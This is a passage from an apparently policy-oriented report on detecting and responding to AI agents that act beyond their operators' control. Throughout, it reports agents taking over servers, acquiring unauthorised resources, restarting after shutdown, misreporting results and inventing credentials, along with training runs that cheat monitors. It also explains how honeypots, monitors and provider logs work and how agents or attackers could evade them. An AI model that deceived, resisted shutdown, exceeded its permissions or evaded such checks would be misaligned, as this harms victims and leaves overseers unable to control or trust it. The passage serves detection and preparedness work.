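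In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect no single source of evidence to be enough. They propose "detection-in-depth", which combines evidence from the point where an agent connects, from its activity inside a network, and from comparisons between organisations. The report covers agents that attack computer systems, usually on someone's orders, so most of its proposals help to show that an AI acted, and fewer help to show that it acted without instructions.

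### Honeypots built for agents

A honeypot is a decoy system placed on a network to attract and record intruders. Legitimate users have no reason to access it, so almost any contact is suspicious. An ordinary honeypot does not show whether the intruder is a person, a script or an AI.

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, built a honeypot to try to detect AI agents that hack into computers. Reworr and Volkov's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes deliberately vulnerable servers carrying text aimed at language models. The team started from Cowrie, an open-source decoy that imitates a server accepting remote logins. According to a post about the project, *Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot*, the servers had weak credentials, and the team made them findable through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

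The researchers hid instructions in the text that the server displays to anyone who connects. A language model may obey them by running a command that nobody else would have reason to run. An ordinary script ignores the instructions because it cannot interpret them, and a human intruder is unlikely to comply. The researchers also timed the replies, because an agent answers much faster than a person can read and type. The timing would therefore distinguish an agent from a person who followed the instructions out of curiosity.

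By early 2026 the honeypot had recorded over 21 million connection attempts, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The team identified 14 possible agents, or one per 1.5 million attempts. Three of these passed both tests, or one confirmed agent per seven million attempts. At this volume, a test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would produce 21 false positives. The actual number may be smaller, because most connections probably ended before either test could apply, but the three confirmed cases are still much better evidence than the other 11.

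The low count is weak evidence that agents were rare. These decoys looked like low-value targets and mostly attracted opportunistic scanning. The tests also miss people who use AI for only part of an attack, as well as agents that ignore planted instructions or deliberately slow down. Neither test shows whether anyone had instructed the three confirmed agents.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest catching agents that have escaped their operators with honeypots, which are decoys that imitate things such agents would need, such as specialised chips, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. They call this idea speculative and acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of telling an uncontrolled agent from a highly autonomous one that still answers to a person. A honeypot might sometimes help by getting the agent to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gave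 it. If an agent instructed to reconcile invoices turned up in a decoy data centre, there would be strong reason to suspect it had gone rogue. Pauses before major steps could suggest that a person was approving them, but a lack of pauses would be only weak evidence that an agent was uncontrolled, since a criminal can also leave an agent to work alone.

Decoys might have helped in at least one of the 2026 cases. In May and again in July, OpenAI's agents picked up credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. If Hugging Face had planted fake credentials in similar places, an agent might have tried one in May, weeks before the break-in. The alert would have looked like an alert for any other credential theft, but it would have given staff a reason to investigate. A decoy would not have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which went straight to a real company.

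Intruders can also learn to recognise decoys. Shodan offers a score for how likely an address is to be a honeypot, and a harness could check it automatically. If a popular attack tool included this check, all its users would have it. People are still bad at avoiding decoys. In the largest study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers engaged with decoys on a network, including those whom the researchers had warned. We don't yet know whether agents would do the same. An intruder that recognises a decoy can also feed it false evidence. Some human attackers have done this to get other defenders to block the websites of legitimate security companies.

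### Verifiable identifiers

Agents could instead identify themselves with an agent identifier, a signed digital credential that an agent presents whenever it contacts another system. The credential carries a lasting serial number and usually details such as who operates the agent and what it may do. The receiving system checks the signature against a registry, which also records whether the operator has withdrawn the credential.

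Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital whose agent submits claims to an insurer. The agent requests a patient's old insurance records, which its declared permissions don't cover. The insurer blocks the agent and calls the hospital, which is named in the agent's credential. Hospital staff check their logs and find that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

An identifier therefore shows immediately that the visitor is an AI and helps the recipient see when the AI exceeds its limits. The cause remains unknown until the operator investigates. In the invented case, the cause was an attack, so the hospital had no control incident under the US agencies' October definition, although it would have looked exactly like one to the insurer.

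However, the most worrying agents are the least likely to carry identifiers. Attackers who run their own models can leave them out, steal someone else's or keep changing them. Agents that work through an ordinary web browser have no straightforward way to present an identifier. In one study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, 6 of 30 agents were already imitating human web traffic. OpenAI's July agents entered Hugging Face with strangers' credentials, so they would have appeared in Hugging Face's systems as human users.

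A missing identifier would be informative only if most legitimate agents had one. That seems some way off, because developers are building dozens of incompatible schemes, and some existing schemes verify only the organisation behind an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with critical infrastructure, especially healthcare and finance, where regulators could require identifiers under existing rules on security and record-keeping.

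### Victims' logs and the CISA alert

Victims' logs are the most direct evidence of what an intruder did. They can show the order of events, the accounts used and sometimes the address the intruder came from. But someone has to read them. Security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unreviewed, according to a study cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

Logs are much weaker evidence of whether the intruder was an AI. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI about how outsiders might detect a loss of control. One security engineer said of years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats worked better. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences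 between agents and people, since both use the same devices and interfaces, and advised treating agents as human intruders.

That advice is sensible for a defender who needs to stop a break-in, but it doesn't help a government learn how often agents break in. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), a Lawfare article from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, claims that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

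Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert that is partly relevant to this claim. MeriTalk reports that the agency had responded to many incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which use language models to automate stages of an attack. The targets included civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA named five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The FBI had warned about ARTEX on 13 November.

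CISA can evidently recognise some known tools in the cases that reach it, but this is well short of a systematic method, since an attack with an unfamiliar harness could easily be classified as conventional. CISA also gave no number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell what share of attacks involve agents or whether that share is rising. Given the alert, the honeypot's three confirmed agents look like a poor guide to the threat by late 2026.

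The alert also helps explain why recognition is hard. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers hit more organisations, by more routes and at greater speed, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. A single victim may therefore see nothing new in its logs, while a body that compared many victims' logs might notice the same methods appearing in more places at once than a human team could manage.

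CISA attributes these attacks to malicious people using AI tools. The attacks are misuse unless an agent went beyond what its user wanted, which a victim would find very hard to establish. CISA advises organisations to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outbound traffic, which would be equally useful signs of a rogue agent. Organisations may have little time to act, since the security vendor Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

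### Records held by model and cloud providers

The company that runs a model can see much more, because it receives the instructions as well as the resulting actions. In the best-known example, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare points out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform, where staff look for abuse.

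Anthropic estimated that agents did 80–90% of the work. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* notes that people still gave direction at critical points, which makes the case misuse rather than rogue behaviour. An outside observer would have struggled to establish this, but Anthropic could see it in the conversations. Anthropic also found that Claude had often overstated its results and sometimes invented data, for instance claiming to have credentials that did not work.

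Outsiders could not verify much of Anthropic's account. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that Anthropic gave no evidence for blaming a Chinese state group. It also did not explain how it had measured the 80–90% figure, or whether that figure counted the human effort of designing the attack. To track the threat through provider reports, a government would need common definitions and some right to check the evidence.

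Attackers can defeat this kind of monitoring by dividing the work between companies, so that each provider sees requests that may look harmless on their own. In an experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, researchers split the writing of malicious code between Llama 70B, an open model, and Claude 3 Opus. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. Attackers have since combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1 in a campaign against the Mexican government. The failure in the rogue cases of 2026 was simpler. The developers had complete records of their own agents but had not read them properly.

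Cloud companies and network operators see less of the content but have a wider view. Many agents run on a local machine and send each reasoning step to a frontier model elsewhere. Fairly few companies host those models, at known addresses, so the traffic is recognisable. One specialist whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

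Monitoring connections to AI models is probably a reliable way to detect rogue agents only in certain places. Many people use the same models for ordinary work, so on most networks this traffic isn't evidence of a rogue agent. On a hospital's drug-dispensing server or an industrial controller, where no AI should be running, a single connection would justify calling the operator. Google has documented malware called PROMPTFLUX that used the company's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour. Such malware is hard to recognise from its code, but its requests would stand out on a machine where nothing should be contacting Gemini.

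### Public sources

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as public posts, code repositories, company filings and internet address records. It is attractive here because researchers can begin without a court order or a developer's permission. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control, and rate how feasible each is to collect and how much it would reveal. The table gives seven.

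| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users publish of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task required | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that host frontier models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading across machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
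| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in public AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Activity without human pauses, such as days of continuous work | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

Copies spreading across machines are the trace that best fits an escaped agent, but public methods can barely detect them. Bollinger and colleagues nonetheless include detecting them among three priority methods that they say need no cooperation from developers or national security agencies. Their own rating suggests that this is too optimistic. Elsewhere they conclude more cautiously that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

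Published transcripts have the best record so far. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts that users shared between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which a model appeared to pursue hidden aims or deceive its user. In one case, an agent published a hostile article about a software developer who had rejected its code. Unlike most public evidence, a transcript often includes the user's request, so a reader can judge whether the user asked for the behaviour.

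Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months. Some of the rise may reflect more people using agents and posting about them. Users also choose what to share, and can publish only behaviour they noticed. The method is therefore good at finding examples but poor at measuring how common they are. It would have missed OpenAI's July agents because no user could see their records.

Bollinger and colleagues published their paper on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and had no confirmed case to test their methods on. The later cases left public traces. OpenAI's agents created a public repository on Hugging Face in May, and Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public registry, but nothing in the package distinguished it from the many that criminals upload.

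Incident databases depend on someone noticing harm, suspecting an AI and filing a report. No government or company has committed to investigating these reports.

### Open weights and copied weights

There are no provider records when an agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The same would be true if someone stole a closed model's weights, or if an agent copied them to a machine outside the developer's control. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such an agent leaves "close to zero" traces visible from outside while it stays on its operator's hardware. When it goes online, its traffic can look like ordinary browsing. Often the only outside evidence would be a report from someone it had dealt with.

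Many people run models in this way. One analysis found 8,608 collections of open-weight models modified to weaken their safeguards, which together had been downloaded 43.1 million times. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, against 19.2% for the originals. These figures are more relevant to misuse than to rogue behaviour, because they concern obedience to harmful requests, but they give some idea of how much activity no developer can see. The open models are also capable. In April 2026, GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

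The hardware a strong agent needs provides some chance of detecting it. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to 16 specialised chips, and 72 or more for some designs. Another specialist described the models that fit on a computer costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart". Most people who want to run a strong agent therefore have to rent machines, and the rental company has payment details and records of network traffic. Those records may not look unusual, because even a very active agent might generate only five million tokens a day. That would cost about $75 at a commercial provider's prices, and many small businesses spend more.

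Attackers have used an open model for reconnaissance, in a campaign that relied on Claude for the harder steps. It is plausible, though not confirmed, that agents on privately run open models have broken their operators' limits, since closed models have done so and open models work in much the same way. Nobody has counted such cases, and an operator working alone may not notice or report one.

An agent that copied itself, found its own money and machines, and kept going for weeks without an operator remains hypothetical. OpenAI's July agents showed parts of the necessary behaviour when they took over servers and organised themselves through a message board, but they ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. To survive alone, an agent would have to keep buying, stealing or borrowing computing power, and each attempt could bring it into contact with a decoy, a payment company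 or an alert administrator.

Researchers have suggested some signs to look for, none of them tested on a rogue agent. Bollinger and colleagues report one from their interviews, that a rogue agent would probably repair the flaw it used to enter a machine, to keep other intruders out. Human criminals do this too, so it would be a weak clue. Models also write in statistically different ways, and researchers can identify specific versions in controlled conditions. A developer might therefore recognise a stolen copy of its model from text left in a honeypot, although the text could be too short or too mixed with computer commands for the method to work.

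The best opportunity to detect a rogue copy of a closed model is before it leaves the developer, because the weights are very large files and would have to cross a network the developer controls. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoy weight files inside an AI company and raising an alarm if anything reads or moves them. No equivalent precaution exists for open weights, because the developer has already released them. Governments would have to detect agents running on open weights through their contact with other people's systems, and would miss agents that have little such contact.

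### The surveillance objection

The records that reveal most about agents also contain a lot of private information about people. Conversations with a model can include medical questions, legal problems and business secrets. Monitoring traffic to frontier models means recording when everyone on a network uses one, and an identifier that names the person behind an agent could be used to log that person's activities. Because rogue behaviour is rare, nearly all the people in such records would have nothing to do with it. Governments could also keep the system and use it for other purposes.

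Advocates of better detection recognise at least part of this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that keeping detailed identity records may conflict with the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They also warn that methods for identifying attackers from the style of their prompts could expose ordinary users. Bollinger and colleagues say that tapping computing companies' traffic would need different legal authorities and oversight than open-source research does. Yet their interviewees had most confidence in monitoring traffic to frontier models, which comes close to tapping computing companies' traffic.

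Decoys avoid most of the privacy problem because they record only those who interact with them, so nobody has to search strangers' messages. A government honeypot therefore seems the easiest source to justify, though it would still need rules for handling any stolen personal data an intruder brought with it and for dealing with curious people who wandered in.

An organisation that has been broken into can also consent to give investigators the relevant part of its logs, without the government having a permanent feed. Its customers and employees appear in those logs too and haven't consented, so it should remove what the investigation does not need. This doesn't work for victims who haven't noticed the break-in, including at least two of Anthropic's victims.

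Investigators can also ask for less data. Hugging Face and OpenAI could have linked their cases by exchanging a server name and some stolen credentials, without disclosing any customer conversations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would limit disclosure further, including one that would let a central body see that the same agent appears in several reports without learning who filed them. Few organisations use such methods yet.

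Some campaigns may be undetectable from narrow data alone. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that catching an attack spread across several providers may require those providers to share raw records in near real time, and they call for research into the smallest set of signals that would be enough. Until that set is known, it would be reasonable for organisations to routinely share addresses, agent identifiers and scrambled versions of stolen credentials, and for investigators to obtain conversations only in a particular case and with legal authority.

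## Stopping an agent, and handling a national emergency

Once someone notices an agent acting outside its limits, the operator has to stop it, work out what it did and decide when agents may run again. Practices 5 to 7 of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) cover these jobs. The agencies wrote for operators, and most of their advice assumes that somebody can still end the run, but a government also has to plan for an incident in which nobody can.

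### From the alert to the shutdown

In the invented example, an agent finds an exposed password and logs in to another firm's server, and a monitor flags the login. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want the operator's systems to shut down the affected run automatically and pause similar agents. People are often too slow to do this. At OpenAI on 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin.

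NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to write a control policy in advance that sets a response for each defined scenario, and to build a way to enforce it automatically. Staff then have fewer judgements to make while the agent is still running.

Automatic shutdown depends on the accuracy of the monitor that triggers it. In the worked example on monitoring, only about one alert in 240 was real. If every alert ended a run, staff would probably disable the system within days. They would be more likely to keep a policy that paused a run on a weak signal until a person had looked at it, and ended the run on a strong signal, such as an attempt to use a planted password.

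Similar agents may run the same model with the same instructions, so a hundred copies working on the same research question could all try the same password. The agencies want operators to investigate whether these agents were involved or whether control over them has failed in the same way. Deciding which agents count as similar is difficult, because a narrow definition could leave a participant running and a broad one could halt a hospital's scheduling because of an incident at a law firm. The choice is much easier for an operator that already has an inventory. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar advises companies to record each agent's owner, its access and the model it runs on.

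### Why switching off one machine may not be enough

An agent often runs its commands on a different machine from the one running the model. If responders delete the machine that runs the commands, the harness may keep prompting the model, which can still use its other tools. The agent may also have open sessions with outside services, or have started programs elsewhere. In the invented case, the other firm's server would still accept the password from any agent that had read it. OpenAI's agents posted stolen credentials on a shared message board, so stopping the agent that found the credentials would have left them available to all the others.

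Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating a single host may not prevent further unauthorised activity, ExecutiveGov reports, and expressed interest in "authorization-scoped containment". This means drawing the boundary around everything the agent has permission to use, wherever it is. Responders would list the agent's accounts, keys and tokens, revoke each one, and close any open sessions, since changing a password does not always cancel tokens that a service has already issued. They would then check each service's log for activity after the shutdown. The Mitiga executive recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential, which limits the damage if responders overlook one.

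An operator cannot revoke an outside party's password and has to ask the owner to do it, so notifying outside parties is part of containment as well as a duty to them. The victim can lock its own accounts but cannot end the agent's run. By the Mitiga executive's count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party, yet the agencies addressed their practices to organisations that train, test or deploy agents. The criticism that these practices overlook victims is fair, although a breached company can still follow ordinary cybersecurity guidance for most of its response.

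After revoking the credentials, the operator rebuilds the compromised systems and removes anything that could let the activity resume, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden channel between agents.

### Keeping the evidence

Responders who rebuild too quickly can destroy evidence that investigators need. The agencies ask operators to preserve the model's weights, the test environment, the sandbox and network logs, and any rejected actions and tool calls. Rejected calls show what the agent tried before it found something that worked. Operators should also keep intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Training keeps changing the weights, so without a checkpoint the version of the model that caused the incident might no longer exist by the next morning.

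This advice conflicts with the agencies' recommendation to use machines once and then destroy them. An alert should therefore suspend the destruction automatically. The agencies limit preservation to what the investigation requires. This seems right, because the records may contain private information and the weights are dangerous to leave in storage.

The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these requirements with their privacy and record-keeping duties before an incident. It also suggests that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the resulting reports. That may be sound advice for a company, but it could leave a government without the most candid account of what went wrong.

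The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and want models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them. The outside investigators at OpenAI had to rely on a model that had also taken part in the attack, and its summaries tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A model from another developer might avoid some of these mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still share others. People should at least check the facts that the next decision depends on, such as whose systems the agent entered and whether any copy is still running.

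### Restarting, and what training might teach

Before restarting, the operator rebuilds from verified copies of the weights, harness code, machine images and tool settings. It needs to know when the incident began, because any backup made after that point may contain the agent's changes. The operator also patches or reports the flaws the agent exploited, and checks that its monitors, logs, allowlists, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work.

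The agencies then ask for evidence that the new controls would have caught the incident. Staff can, for example, replay the agent's recorded actions through the new monitor and gateway to see when an alarm goes off. But a replay doesn't show how a live agent would respond to being blocked. If the new gateway blocked it at its twelfth step, it might try something else at its thirteenth. The operator should therefore also run the original task many times with fresh copies of the agent, in a sealed copy of the rebuilt system.

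OpenAI's July restart shows the risk of omitting such checks. Its agents were back on the internet within a day, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. Replaying the June runs might have alerted them to it, because the runs' records would have included the agents' posts.

At the end of this process, the operator's leaders record their decision to restart and the remaining risk they have accepted.

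Incidents during training need more care, because the operator's response can change the model. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", meaning procedures that neither reinforce the conduct behind the incident nor make later misconduct harder to detect. These two aims can conflict. Suppose 100 training runs cheat on a task and a monitor catches 80. If the operator does nothing, all 100 keep their high scores and the model learns to cheat. If the operator marks down the 80, the other 20 keep their high scores, and training strengthens whatever those 20 had in common, which probably includes cheating in ways the monitor could not detect.

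An operator could avoid both outcomes by discarding the whole batch, returning to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour, and repairing the task so that cheating no longer earns reward. It could also keep at least one monitor out of the scoring, so that training never rewards the model for evading it. Discarding work wastes expensive computing time, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to penalise the runs it caught and carry on.

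### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but the companies could handle it between themselves. Officials need a way to recognise an incident that companies cannot handle. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, skilled pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It also sets five warning levels above a normal level of 0.

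| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has observed any of the indicators |
| 1 | Indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Incidents are widespread in real use; three or more indicators appear in one case; there is evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm occurs |
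| 5 | Control has fundamentally broken down, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring at scale with few ways to contain it |

Two invented incidents show how the levels might work. In the first, an accounting firm uses an agent to reconcile invoices. The job is slow, so the agent opens an account with a cloud company, charges it to the firm's card and moves some of the work there. The firm notices the charge the next day and closes the account. If nobody reports a similar case, this is level 2, an isolated incident of unauthorised resource acquisition in real use. The same act in a laboratory test would be level 1.

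In the second case, agents running the same model at six hospitals report failed medicine orders as complete, obtain administrator passwords and restart themselves after staff stop them. Several patients miss doses. This continues for two weeks, until the hospitals revoke the agents' credentials. The incident combines deception, unauthorised resource acquisition and self-preserving behaviour with concealment and measurable harm, so it belongs at level 4. It does not reach level 5 because revoking the agents' credentials stopped them.

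The scale is more useful for summarising how the evidence is developing than for deciding what to do during an incident. It is unclear whether level 4 requires all of its conditions or any one of them. If measurable harm is enough, the accounting firm's card bill might qualify. The levels also depend heavily on whether an incident happened in a test or in real use, but in July agents in a controlled evaluation did measurable harm to a real company.

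RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, had identified a more basic gap. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate a risk either. The recommendations cover three stages:

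- For detection, governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it, develop standard tests, and share more information, including about who holds large amounts of computing power.
- For escalation, developers should set out protocols and rehearse them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.
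- For containment, developers should prepare measures that they can apply quickly and adapt. Governments should help secure model weights and the techniques used to build models.

These steps would give officials better information, but someone would still have to choose the thresholds. In October 2026, the US agencies asked each operator to set its own severity scores and listed incident severity scores as an area for future work. A company could therefore rate an incident as critical even if no government office had agreed to treat it as critical.

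A workable threshold would depend on facts that responders can check within hours. For example, officials could be justified in waking a minister if the operator could not account for every copy of the agent and any copy still had access to a system on which lives depend. They would not need to know why the agent had acted. The hospital case would have met that test on its first day if the staff could not find all the agents, long before anyone had established a pattern across six sites.

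### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has also tested what senior officials would want in a far worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

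Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only in the fourth run did all the participants have government experience. RAND had invited officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players must decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks without knowing who is responsible. Their options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators have attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents,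 which are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

Attribution caused the players the most trouble. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war and might call for moving forces towards the Taiwan Strait, while an attack by rogue agents would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

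The players also found that the government lacked much of what they wanted to use:

- They had no reliable way to shut down particular robots, vehicles or industrial systems. They would need the help of the manufacturers, some of them abroad, and did not know which systems were most at risk.
- The government could not analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Most of the expertise was in private companies, and the evidence was with the owners of the affected networks.
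- In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate a response.
- They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a channel to China set up before the crisis.
- They had no detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

In the two runs that discussed the public's role, the players disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some favoured a form of civil defence in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines. Others thought people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

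An exercise of this kind shows what informed people ask for once they have accepted the premise. It provides little evidence about how likely the premise is, or whether the things they asked for would work. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may have some of the missing capabilities, which would be a better test. However, a real incident supports the worry about attribution. In the scenario, it took a week to establish that AI agents were responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI needed nine days to recognise the Hugging Face intruders as its own agents. Had people died in that break-in, officials might have spent those days wondering whether a foreign state was to blame.

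### Control that is costly to regain, and control that is gone

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers cases in which stopping the run no longer works. It uses a narrow definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. What a government should pay for depends on which of the two it is.

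If control is extremely costly to regain, money spent on response can still help. The government needs people with the authority and the means to contain the system, remove it and restore normal life. If control is impossible to regain, no response plan can succeed, so the money has to go into resilience beforehand. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that large power stations should keep a physical shutdown that people control and no software can override. The aim is to move as many scenarios as possible from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

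The costly cases divide further by cause, into accidental and adversarial. In accidental cases, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely for people to keep up. Responders then need circuit breakers that cut connections automatically and allow a quick reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge. In adversarial cases, a system works against human control, and responders need to escalate in deliberate steps, each more severe than the last, authorised at a higher level, and kept in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

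Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents by the containment they warrant. Responders can contain a Class 0 incident within a single data centre. Class 1 requires significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down parts of a cloud network. Class 2 requires a wide-scale emergency shutdown of infrastructure, possibly including electricity. The incidents of 2026 would have called for Class 0 measures at most, and the majority would fall outside the definition because regaining control was not extremely costly.

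The drastic measures have severe limits. Michael Vermeer, a co-author of the "Robot Insurgency" report, assessed last-resort technical options in a separate RAND study. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, shutting down the entire global network would be particularly difficult. Partial disruption is more feasible, but the rogue systems would probably keep spreading. An AI built to hunt them might need as much freedom as they have, which could create a second control problem. Vermeer is unsure whether a related idea, software that competes with the rogue systems for computing resources, would work. Shutting down power on the scale of Class 2 would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

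Containment also has to last until responders have removed the rogue system. If they restore networks sooner, the emergency can begin again, perhaps from dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices. But containment itself does harm, and each extra day of searching adds to it.

Gruetzemacher's rule is that officials should take a measure only when the damage from the incident would be roughly as great as the damage from the measure itself. The rule becomes more useful with probabilities added. Suppose a shutdown would cost $2 billion, the incident might otherwise cost $50 billion, and the shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing that loss. The shutdown is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds:

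2 ÷ (50 × 0.5) = 0.08, or 8%

If better backup systems halved the cost of the shutdown to $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 4%, and officials could act on weaker evidence. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones precisely during a crisis. But the calculation supports Gruetzemacher's argument that leaders are more likely to act in time if they have prepared for the harm containment would do, for instance with food reserves and spare power supplies.

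The framework has weaknesses, several of which Gruetzemacher acknowledges. The boundaries between classes are vague. The paper also leaves out detection, which is a serious omission because the choice between a circuit breaker and escalation depends on whether a system is working against people, and responders seldom know this at the start. Gruetzemacher describes resilience as politically tractable and immediately actionable. That may be true of storing food, but fitting physical controls throughout a country's power system would take years and a great deal of money, and Gruetzemacher concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage an effort on that scale.

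### What the US has built since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. It covers three scenarios: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign state, and the use of a publicly released model to make biological weapons.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. In the first 48 hours after detecting the danger, the government would halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Wasil and colleagues argue that the best time to intervene is before the acceleration begins. They therefore propose that officials interview researchers at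 the leading companies regularly, perhaps monthly, and place resident inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants.

Their ten recommendations also include a hotline staffed by specialists, an emergency preparedness unit, regular drills, clearer responsibilities for each agency, and written plans with "triggers" for activating them. The plan for the first 48 hours depends heavily on those triggers. Halting a company's work requires legal authority and an official willing to use it on incomplete evidence. The leaders in the scenario have already rejected their own staff's request to halt.

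Federal policy has since moved in this direction, mainly through guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for the government to add AI incidents to its existing response doctrine, according to Raunak and Cihon's workshop slides. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) still described the government as "playing catch-up" and named incident response as one of three capacities it needed. NIST held its workshop in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the October practices as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation.

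According to MeriTalk, NIST's next steps include a standing community of specialists who would exchange lessons and help plan tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based rehearsals. A group within NIST's AI consortium will discuss how to respond to incidents involving highly capable agents on long tasks. NIST warns that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

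This work covers the first hours of an incident at a cooperative company much better than it covers a national emergency. The October practices are voluntary guidance for operators. They do not create an emergency unit, place inspectors inside companies or give officials a trigger for intervening.

### Whether extreme cases take effort from ordinary ones

One could object that this planning draws scarce specialists away from the incidents that actually happen. The 2026 cases required someone to read an alert properly and revoke some passwords, not a plan for shutting down the power grid. Many AI failures are more mundane still. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, draw on a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents and list unintentional failures such as user error, discrimination and data that no longer resemble what a model was trained on.

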